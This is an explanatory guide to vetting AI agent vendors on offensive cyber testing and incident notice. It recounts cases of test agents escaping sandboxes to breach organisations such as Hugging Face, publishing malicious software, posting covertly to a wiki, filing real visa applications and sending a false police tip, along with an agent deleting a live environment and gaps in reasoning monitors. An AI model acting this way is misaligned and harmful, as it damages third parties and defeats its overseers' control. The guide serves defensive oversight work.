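# What to ask AI vendors about offensive cyber testing and notice of agent incidents

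## Who is who when a company buys an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, while an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Companies buy agents to answer customers, process claims, write software and do other work that involves several steps and systems. The seller is often a software firm that did not train the AI model in its product, so the buyer also depends on a model developer it may never have dealt with.

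A buyer in that position needs to find out two things beyond the usual security checks. The first is whether anyone has tested the underlying model for offensive cyber capability, which is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems when directed to. The second is what notice the vendor must give after an agent incident, which is when an agent steps outside its authorised scope and touches a real system, account or person.

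Both questions became pressing in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems. An article in the National Law Review warned companies that buy AI tools that an agent with credentials and the ability to run code can cause something closer to a cyber incident than a product defect. Until then, most worry about AI had been about invented facts, bias and poor summaries. The agent discussed in the article was reportedly being tested when it got loose, so customers have a stake in how developers test. They also have a stake in prompt notice, because some disclosures came months after the incidents.

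### An insurer, its agent and the companies behind it

Suppose an insurer buys a customer-service agent from a software firm, and the agent runs on a model that a third company trained. A policyholder writes that a pipe has burst and asks whether her policy covers the damage. The software firm's program sends her message to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the agent may use. The model returns text, which can include a request such as looking up her policy. The program runs the lookup with a login that the insurer issued and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the agent has answered her, opened a claim and perhaps booked a plumber through the plumbing firm's website.

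A model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it carries out the model's requests, and whoever writes that program decides which ones to allow. But the model generates the requests, including any that nobody foresaw, and its skill limits what an unforeseen request can accomplish.

Tools that change something in an external system grew from about a quarter of agent tool usage to 65% over 16 months, according to a UK government review of more than 177,000 agent tools. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best cited the review at an August 2026 meeting, according to minutes from NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators. He said insurers were more cautious, and most of the agents he saw at insurers were pilots or did low-stakes work.

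| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Its own test results; traffic to the model, as far as its terms allow | Training, refusals and filters; which model versions stay on sale |
| Vendor | The software firm | The agent's instructions, tool requests and logs | Choice of model, list of tools, approval steps |
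| Cloud host | The company whose servers run the product | Machines and network connections | The infrastructure, and the network limits it offers the vendor |
| Buyer | The insurer | Logs of its own systems; whatever records the vendor shares | The logins it issues and the tasks it hands over |
| Affected party | The plumbing firm, if the agent goes further than making a booking | Its own logs | Its own defences |

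No party in the table sees the whole path from the model to the plumbing firm's website. The insurer has a contract with the software firm but often has none with the model developer. The plumbing firm may have no contract with any of them. An evaluator, a team or outside body that tests a model or product, may know a lot about the model but nothing about the insurer.

Buyers will see other names for these parties. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, calls the developer a "model provider", the software firm an "application provider" and the insurer an "AI customer", according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance has a separate role for a company that supplies the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates models and tools. When such a company is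 involved, there is one more company between the insurer and the model's developer.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an organisation take on the risk management tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that rule, offensive testing falls first to the model developer, which can test the model with its refusals and filters switched off. The software firm and the insurer are responsible for limiting tools and logins. Whoever holds the logs that show what the agent did is responsible for giving notice, because the plumbing firm's own logs may record only an unusual visitor.

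### What the usual checks catch

Vendor due diligence means the checks a buyer makes before signing a contract and repeats at intervals afterwards. It usually starts with a security questionnaire, in which the vendor describes its own controls, such as who has access to what, how it encrypts data, and how fast it fixes known flaws. A questionnaire exposes vendors that have no answer, but it is less useful for checking whether a polished answer is true, so buyers also ask for an audit report.

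The usual audit report for software services is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). An independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, while availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy are optional. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An auditor can find, for example, that former employees kept their logins or that programmers changed live code without review. But the vendor may exclude its suppliers from the audit, so a clean report on the vendor may not cover the model developer. If the developer has its own SOC 2 report, that report covers how well the developer guards its own systems and is not evidence of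 what the model could do to other organizations' systems.

The data processing agreement is a contract annex governing how the vendor handles the buyer's personal data. It typically limits what the vendor may do with the data, which subcontractors may handle them and how long the vendor may keep them. It usually also requires notice of data breaches, which a buyer can easily mistake for a general promise to report incidents. Suppose the insurer's agent breaks into the plumbing firm's booking system but exposes no policyholder's data. A clause that covers only the insurer's personal data gives the insurer no right to hear about the intrusion.

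To learn about the model's own abilities, the insurer needs the system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests and risks at release. The usual file may not include it. Barrett and colleagues recommend making this kind of documentation public, though they accept that developers may withhold details of security vulnerabilities to reduce misuse. To find the right card, the insurer needs to know which model and version the agent runs on.

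Erika Dean, head of security at the software company Tricentis, says in Help Net Security's *Production data in testing is still common* that she walks away when a vendor cannot or will not explain whether it wraps another company's model. She wants control over data, which is also why she rejects vendors for some answers about where they store data, how long they keep it and whether they train on it. Banks have also had trouble finding out what AI vendors' products depend on. IANS's *How Banking CISOs are Getting Ahead of Third-Party Risk in 2026* (2026), based on nearly 290 exchanges with security leaders in banking, reports that AI vendors bring in opaque dependencies that older assessments were not designed to find.

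A buyer has reason to ask about both an agent's autonomy and the model behind it. An adviser quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in its news service argues that a financial business needs to know the extent of an agent's autonomy more than how the agent works. That seems right for deciding which tasks to hand over. Knowing the autonomy granted helps less when an agent exceeds it, because the damage then depends partly on how good the model is at getting past other people's defences.

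### What the standard questionnaires ask

Few buyers write their questions from scratch. Many use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* gives 19 September 2025 as the release date for the 2026 edition. A browser version followed in March 2026, and Shared Assessments (2026) describes its content as unchanged. The Cloud Security Alliance has a newer questionnaire for AI. Its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) came out on 23 June and has 320 questions tied to a catalogue of 247 controls. Financial firms also have a workbook from FS-ISAC, their body for sharing information on cyber threats. The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (FS-ISAC, 2024) explains the workbook, which produces a longer or shorter questionnaire according to risk. The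 insurer's agent would call for the longest, Level 3, because it writes to customers.

The topics these publishers name are mostly about protecting the model. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists the Alliance's model-security controls, which deal with poisoned models, unauthorised access, theft of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The SIG's main AI addition for 2026 is a set of references to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, with fairness, transparency and accountability as the stated aims. FS-ISAC's seven categories include data privacy, model training, information security and legal compliance. None of the three names offensive cyber testing, in which the model acts as the attacker, as a topic.

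Headings such as "model validation" and "information security" are broad enough to include a question about a model's cyber capability. But a vendor could also respond under either heading with its latest penetration test, in which hired testers attack the vendor's own systems, and that response would look acceptable on the form. The insurer should therefore check whichever questionnaire it uses for a question about whether the model itself could break into systems, and add one if there is none.

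The Alliance comes closest to addressing agents that reach outside systems. Williams (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches AI risk initiative*, reports that an annex to the Alliance's AI controls targets loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. The main catalogue also has a control on testing the response to AI incidents, which Bregkou counts among the catalogue's additions to AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Such testing is useful, but a vendor could still rehearse a response that never includes telling the customer.

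The other two questionnaires mainly help buyers identify the companies in the supply chain. Even the shortest version of FS-ISAC's includes a question about the underlying model. New SIG questions require vendors to show that they know their own critical suppliers, according to *SIG 2026*, a summary by Mitratech, which sells the questionnaire in its software. The answers to either questionnaire should identify the model developer, which lets the buyer find the system card.

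The wording of a commercial assessment can be narrow. ProcessUnity, for example, scheduled an AI section with eight controls for March 2026. One of its questions is whether the vendor logs every model version and keeps an auditable record of changes. The insurer needs that answer because test results for one version may not hold for the next. But the software firm could truthfully say yes without knowing whether anyone had tested either version for offensive capability.

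In this literature, "notice" often means notice of product changes. AFME, the trade association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, asks vendors for adequate notice of planned AI releases and a way to switch AI functions on and off. Imsirovic also spoke to the US regulators about notice of important updates, and warned that insurers can find it much harder to obtain controls that depend on the vendor's contract, such as that notice or the right to test.

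The insurer will also have to answer questions itself. Twelve US states have been piloting a questionnaire on insurers' use of AI, and as of August, NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting. The draft asks how an insurer validates and tests AI systems from vendors, who built each high-risk model and when it was last tested. It defines harms in terms of consumers and the insurer's finances, so an intrusion into the plumbing firm's systems would count only for what it cost the insurer or its policyholders.

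### What the governments' joint guidance offers a buyer

On 30 April 2026, cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; NSA, 2026). It is the closest thing to an official text for the insurer's situation, but it contains no list of questions for suppliers, so the buyer has to turn its practices into questions. The agencies address most of their advice on design and development to the companies that build agents, and add that organisations choosing agents "may want to reference" the same practices.

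Several of the agencies' recommendations are easy to turn into questions for a vendor. The agencies want developers to test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, before release, and to vary the agent's tools, resources and autonomy during tests. They want red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, to include capability elicitation, meaning deliberate attempts to draw out unexpected abilities. They also recommend regular checks on whether an agent can get round its own safeguards. So the insurer can ask the software firm whether anyone ran these tests, on which model version and with which tools connected. Elicitation can fairly be read to include offensive cyber capability, but the agencies do not single it out there, so a vendor that had tested only for other unexpected abilities could claim to have followed the advice.

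The guidance is more explicit about procuring components. It refers buyers to American guidance on the software bill of materials, an inventory of the parts inside a product. One of its scenarios shows why, using an agent much like the insurer's. A company's customer-support agent uses another supplier's scheduling component that had received broad access without a thorough review. An attacker takes over the component, reaches account functions that should have required new permission for each use, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The damage stays inside the company that bought the agent.

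The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An insurer that lets an agent open claims and read policy files has arguably already gone beyond that advice. For incidents, the agencies recommend tested response procedures and a clear allocation of legal responsibility. Their recommended practices do not include suppliers telling customers that an agent has entered someone's systems, and the agencies set no deadline for such notice.

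## How a vendor's agent can reach someone's systems

A vendor can give notice only of intrusions it knows about, and what it knows depends on how the agent got in. There are four routes into a company's systems. The company's own agent can exceed its authority. An agent that a model developer is training or testing can get onto the internet and enter from outside. An agent belonging to another customer of the same developer can do the same. A person can also use the model to attack the company on purpose.

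For the insurer with the customer-service agent, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | Who probably sees it first | Who has the logs | Contract with the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own agent exceeds its authority | The insurer, if something visibly breaks; otherwise perhaps the software firm | The insurer for its own systems; the software firm for the agent's instructions and tool requests | Yes, with the software firm |
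| A developer's agent gets out during training or testing | The developer or an outside evaluator, if either is watching; sometimes the insurer | The developer or evaluator; the insurer has only its own side | Often none |
| Another customer's agent gets in | The insurer, as unexplained activity | The other customer and its vendor; the developer for traffic to the model | Usually none |
| A person attacks with the model | The insurer, or the developer's misuse team | The attacker; the developer too, if the model runs on its servers | None |

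In October 2026, three US agencies made a related distinction in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" in the guidance is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The term excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent.

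A buyer will meet cases that fall on both sides of that line. For example, a fraudster might hide instructions in an email, and the insurer's agent might follow them and open other people's policy files. A person caused the incident, but the evidence is in the insurer's logs and the software firm's records, just as it would be if the agent had gone wrong unprompted. For deciding who can give notice, it is more useful to sort cases by who has the records than by who is to blame.

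### The buyer's own agent

Some oversteps are obvious. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that received a routine bug-fix task in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours.

A smaller overstep could go unnoticed for a long time. If the insurer's agent opens policy files it does not need, the insurer's logs show a valid login being used for permitted access. To find out why the agent opened the files, the insurer needs the software firm's record of the instructions the agent had received and the tools it had requested. Someone also has to be checking what the agent does. In interviews with 14 practitioners, Bollinger and colleagues found that operators review an agent's output less critically once it has proved useful, and lose track of what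 it has done.

The insurer at least has a contract with the software firm, so it can negotiate for those records and for prompt notice. The situation is harder if the agent moves from the insurer's systems into the plumbing firm's. To the plumbing firm, the intruder is another company's agent, and the insurer may have to explain what happened using logs that the software firm holds.

### Agents in training and testing

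Developers often switch off safeguards when they test offensive capability, to measure what the model can do without them. They rely on isolated test environments to contain the model, and in 2026 several of those environments turned out to be open or breakable.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected one of the resulting intrusions itself and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous agent system. The company could reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model they ran on.

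OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to work out that the agents were OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's research systems set off an internal investigation. The next day, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and said so publicly on 21 July.

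The affected party noticed the intrusion first, but the companies needed records from both sides to identify the intruder. An ordinary clause on notifying customers would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI was the customer.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. As early as late May, an internal team saw agents getting internet access they should not have had, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging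 Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. A developer that monitors its products well may still have no monitoring on some of its research.

Hugging Face is the most severe case OpenAI has found, but there are many others. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives a fuller count of more than 100 notices sent by 26 September. OpenAI has roughly 50 petabytes of data to go through and has said the work will take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

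OpenAI is starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site, so an organisation with a milder case may wait a long time to hear about it. OpenAI also withholds the names of affected parties it thinks need protecting, so the insurer can't look up whether the plumbing firm or its own software supplier was affected.

A buyer's data can also leak from a developer without any agent entering the buyer's systems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), based on OpenAI's update, reports that research agents transmitted training and evaluation data while using third-party services, and that OpenAI has been removing user images from hosting sites. If the insurer's contract lets the developer train on policyholders' messages, such a leak matters as much as an intrusion.

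Two outside researchers searching the open web in late August found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board. The activity dated from May, and OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without making it public, according to The Next Web, which cites Reuters. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded the activity as misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, but handled the Hugging Face breach through its conventional incident response. A vendor that promises to report "security incidents" might not think that promise covers something like the wiki edits.

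After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases. It found three, spread over six runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions told them they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published on 30 July, and neither had detected anything.

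In the case with the most serious impact, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that a model had published during its test. One of these systems belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted, so an agent can evidently affect organisations that it isn't targeting.

The review of 141,006 runs missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August in a further set of runs with internet access, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. It says it has notified all the affected parties. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four cases came from test environments built by the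 same outside partner. The January case gives buyers a reason to ask which records a search covered, because the original review left out the runs containing it.

Agents under test can also cause trouble without breaking into anything. Hoefer describes a Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A security team watching for intruders would probably have missed both cases, because the agents used channels open to the public.

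The first account of an incident may come from an outside evaluator instead of the developer. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cyber testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5, running without cyber safeguards, and adds that the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the incident was not caused by a leak in the test environment. If the insurer asks only about tests the developer runs itself, the answer could leave out an incident like this.

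Meta and Google have also made disclosures, so a buyer has reason to ask even if its vendor doesn't use models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Few of the affected parties are on record as having noticed before someone told them. Hugging Face noticed on its own, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not. *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026), from the minor outlet EconoTimes, reports that several Indian businesses were also unaware that agents under test had read their confidential files. These numbers are too small to give a rate, and OpenAI's total of more than 100 notifications doesn't show how many recipients already knew. Cases that neither side noticed are missing from the record. Hugging Face is a technology company that uses AI to sift its security alerts, and a business without such tools, such as a plumbing firm, is unlikely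 to detect intrusions as well.

### Another customer's agent

In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Valeska Bloch of the law firm Allens warns that agents deployed by competitors, government agencies or seemingly unrelated parties could get into any organisation's systems. This is a forecast, but the insurer's own agent is a fair example of how it could happen, since it already books appointments through other firms' websites.

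The insurer would probably notice such an agent, if at all, as odd activity in its logs, and it could be hard to tell whose agent it was. OpenAI's agents operated partly through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so an address in one victim's logs might have led to another victim. The logs that would identify the agent's user belong to the other customer, its vendor and the developer. None of them necessarily has a contract with the insurer. Even if the insurer depends on the same developer, the developer may owe the other customer confidentiality.

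The insurer also can't assume that the developer would notice. In a case from 2025, a program called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write spam for about 80,000 websites. The activity went unnoticed for four months, until the security firm SentinelOne reported it and OpenAI revoked the account, according to OODA Loop. The spammers acted deliberately rather than losing control of an agent, but the case shows why a developer can miss harmful activity. A request for one marketing message looks harmless, and the developer may not see the thousands of websites where the messages end up.

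### Deliberate attacks

When a person uses a model to break into organisations, the developer sometimes finds out by monitoring its own accounts. OpenAI (2025) describes focusing more on attackers' patterns of behaviour than on isolated interactions with a model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with minimal human input. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* discusses that case and a month-long operation in which attackers used Claude to help take large amounts of data from Mexican government agencies.

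A developer has records of an attacker's use of its model only if the model runs on the developer's servers. An attacker who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, leaves no trace with the company that trained it. When Hugging Face first examined its intrusion, it could not tell whether it was facing an open-weight model or a hosted one whose restrictions someone had bypassed.

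An attacker with an account has agreed to the developer's usage policy, but that agreement doesn't give the victim a right to be told about violations. The insurer can ask whether the developer warns organisations it identifies as targets in its misuse investigations. Otherwise, the insurer has to rely on the same defences it would use against any other attacker.

### What the buyer cannot see in a vendor's cloud

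The insurer's agent is part of a cloud service, so it runs on servers the software firm owns or rents. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish this arrangement from enterprise agents hosted in the cloud, agents that run partly on local machines, and fully local agents, because each leaves different traces. Many of the most informative traces, such as records of the model's activity and internal logs of requests to it, are available only to the providers.

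When the agent looks up a policy, the request reaches the insurer's systems, and the insurer can record the login, the time and the file. But when the agent contacts the plumbing firm's website, the connection runs from the software firm's servers to the plumbing firm. It never crosses the insurer's network, so the insurer's firewall and monitoring tools can't record it. The insurer also can't see what the model wrote before making a request, which requests the software firm's program blocked, or whether the firm has switched models without saying so. If the firm serves several customers from the same servers, the insurer can't see whether another customer's agent has tried to access its data.

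Planting decoys is one way to get a little evidence independently. The newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, researchers sent roughly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Third parties visited the addresses and tried the credentials, and Dragos reported evidence that some providers had been compromised.

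The insurer could plant its own decoys among the records its agent handles. If someone used one, the insurer would know that information had leaked, but not whether it had leaked through the agent, the software firm or one of the firm's suppliers. It would learn nothing from a decoy about what the agent had done to the plumbing firm.

### Questions on reach

The insurer should first ask for a list of the systems, accounts and outside addresses that the vendor's agent can reach, and an explanation of what prevents it from reaching anything else. A sufficient answer describes a block on every destination not on the list, enforced outside the model, with a record of attempts to get past it. It is evasive to reply that the agent has instructions to stay within its task. Anthropic's test models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open. The insurer should also ask about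 the services that the block lets through, because OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service meant to supply them with software.

The next question is whether research agents can access the open internet. A software firm that trains no models will have to ask the model's developer, and should say so. The insurer needs to know whether agents have internet access, whether they run without safeguards, and who or what monitors them, in each of training, the developer's own evaluations and tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI, for example, now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, a requirement specific enough to check later.

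A vendor's statement that all its testing takes place in isolated environments is not enough, since OpenAI and Anthropic could both have said that in good faith before July. An assurance that no customer data was affected is not enough either, because OpenAI could truthfully say that about the Hugging Face incident, even though its agents had broken into another company.

Finally, the insurer should ask whether the vendor could tell if one of these agents had reached the insurer's systems. The insurer can supply its domain names, network addresses and account names, and ask the software firm to have the developer search for them. A developer that has never looked could still say "We have no evidence of access to your systems," so a good answer gives the dates and types of records searched, how long the developer keeps them, and what it has not searched yet.

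A commentary in SC Media suggests a similar test for companies that buy AI evaluations. If the evaluator discovers a fault in its test environment months later, can it identify which past runs used the faulty set-up? The same question applies to a model developer, which has to connect an old run to an outside organisation before it can notify anyone. If the software firm can't get an answer from the developer, it should plainly tell the insurer, so that the insurer knows it may have to discover an intrusion by the developer's agents from its own logs.

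## What offensive capability testing measures

Tests of offensive cyber capability are designed to find the most a model can do when someone directs it to break into computer systems. They help the insurer estimate how far its customer-service agent could get if it strayed into another company's systems, but not how likely the agent is to try.

Methods for testing offensive capability range from written questions to attacks on whole simulated networks. A vendor that has used any of them could truthfully say that its model "has undergone cyber testing", so a buyer needs to know what each one involves.

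### From written questions to simulated networks

The least realistic tests are sets of multiple-choice and open-ended questions about security, scored by the share of correct answers. A high score is evidence that the model knows the subject and could explain it to a would-be attacker, but a model can score well without being able to carry out an attack. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes the state of practice at member firms, warns that models may have seen the questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Once every strong model scores near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

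The Forum's list of benchmarks that its members cite for cyber risk also includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. Programming skill is relevant because attackers also write code, but a vendor that offers only this score has given little evidence of its model's offensive capability.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises by difficulty, and no model could complete the expert ones before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On OpenAI's own CTFs, scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August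 2025 to 76% with another model that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

A CTF score therefore means little without the difficulty level. The Decoder notes that every current frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, so a pass at that level no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. Even an expert-level flag is evidence of only one skill, tested in isolation. The model is also given a target to look for, while a real intruder has to work out what is worth taking. Some older exercises have published solutions that a model may have learned.

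Vulnerability benchmarks score whether a model can produce a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of an open-weight model, includes one called ExploitBench. Another, ExploitGym, tests whether the model can exploit a specified weakness in a remote target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

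In these two benchmarks, the tester points out the weakness, so the scores don't show whether the model could have found it alone. They also don't measure what an intruder does after getting in. Work on real software provides some of the missing evidence. The 81 Firefox flaws in the article's title were previously unknown rather than planted for the model to find, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity. But a count of discoveries isn't a success rate, because it doesn't include the searching that found nothing.

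The cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to link many steps together, is the most realistic of the common tests. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counts the steps completed, so partial attacks get some credit. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

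A model that finishes The Last Ones can take over a small, weakly protected network once it has a foothold. The range has no defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it would be bad at attacking the equipment.

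### The hardest range so far

AISI spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to compromise, and it has many of the protections a careful company would use. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

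AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test was still easier than a real attack on a company with the same protections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons. The range ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small, had no real users and did not depend on cloud services, which is unusual today. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*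 explains that a set-up error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without any login.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, and aren't evidence of a model getting past a capable security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, supports that caution. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual vulnerability research tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion tasks, where Sol had scored 51%. If those tasks are a fair guide, the newer model has improved much more at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

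How well AISI's ranges represent the insurer's risk depends largely on whose systems its agent might reach. The insurer's own security team may be watching for intruders. The plumbing firm probably has no such team, so AISI's ranges, which also lack defenders, resemble its network more closely. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

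### How hard the testers tried

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers did too little to bring the skill out. Elicitation means finding out the most a model can do. Testers give the model suitable tools, write a good program to run it (often called a scaffold), improve its instructions, allow it a large computing budget and switch off its safeguards. If they neglect any of these steps, the score comes out too low and the model looks safer than it is.

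The budget has the most visible effect. Testers usually state it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For one set of self-contained tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt and uses a simple scaffold, to compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

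The gap is wider on a full range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap of 2.5 million. A tester who had stopped each run at that cap would almost certainly have recorded only failures, and could have reported in good faith that the model could not break into a protected network. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. It is therefore useful for a buyer to ask whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped.

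Although a good cyber range is expensive to build, running a model on it a few more times is not, so cost is a poor excuse for a weak testing effort. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and the fastest run cost about $50.

Even AISI describes its Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities, and notes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. Developers also have no standard way of eliciting capabilities, which the Forum acknowledges makes their results hard to compare. A lower score from one developer may reflect a weaker model or less effort by its testers.

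The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing a model before they add safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. The test without safeguards measures the model's skill. With safeguards on, the result also depends on how often the model refuses and what the filters catch, so a skilled model could score low because it refused most of the requests.

OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement matters, but the refusal rate does not measure what the model can do when a prompt gets through, as 8.5% did. AISI ran its ranges with safeguards off, so its results do not describe the models as the public gets them. The insurer needs results with safeguards on and with safeguards off, and each result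 should state which condition applied.

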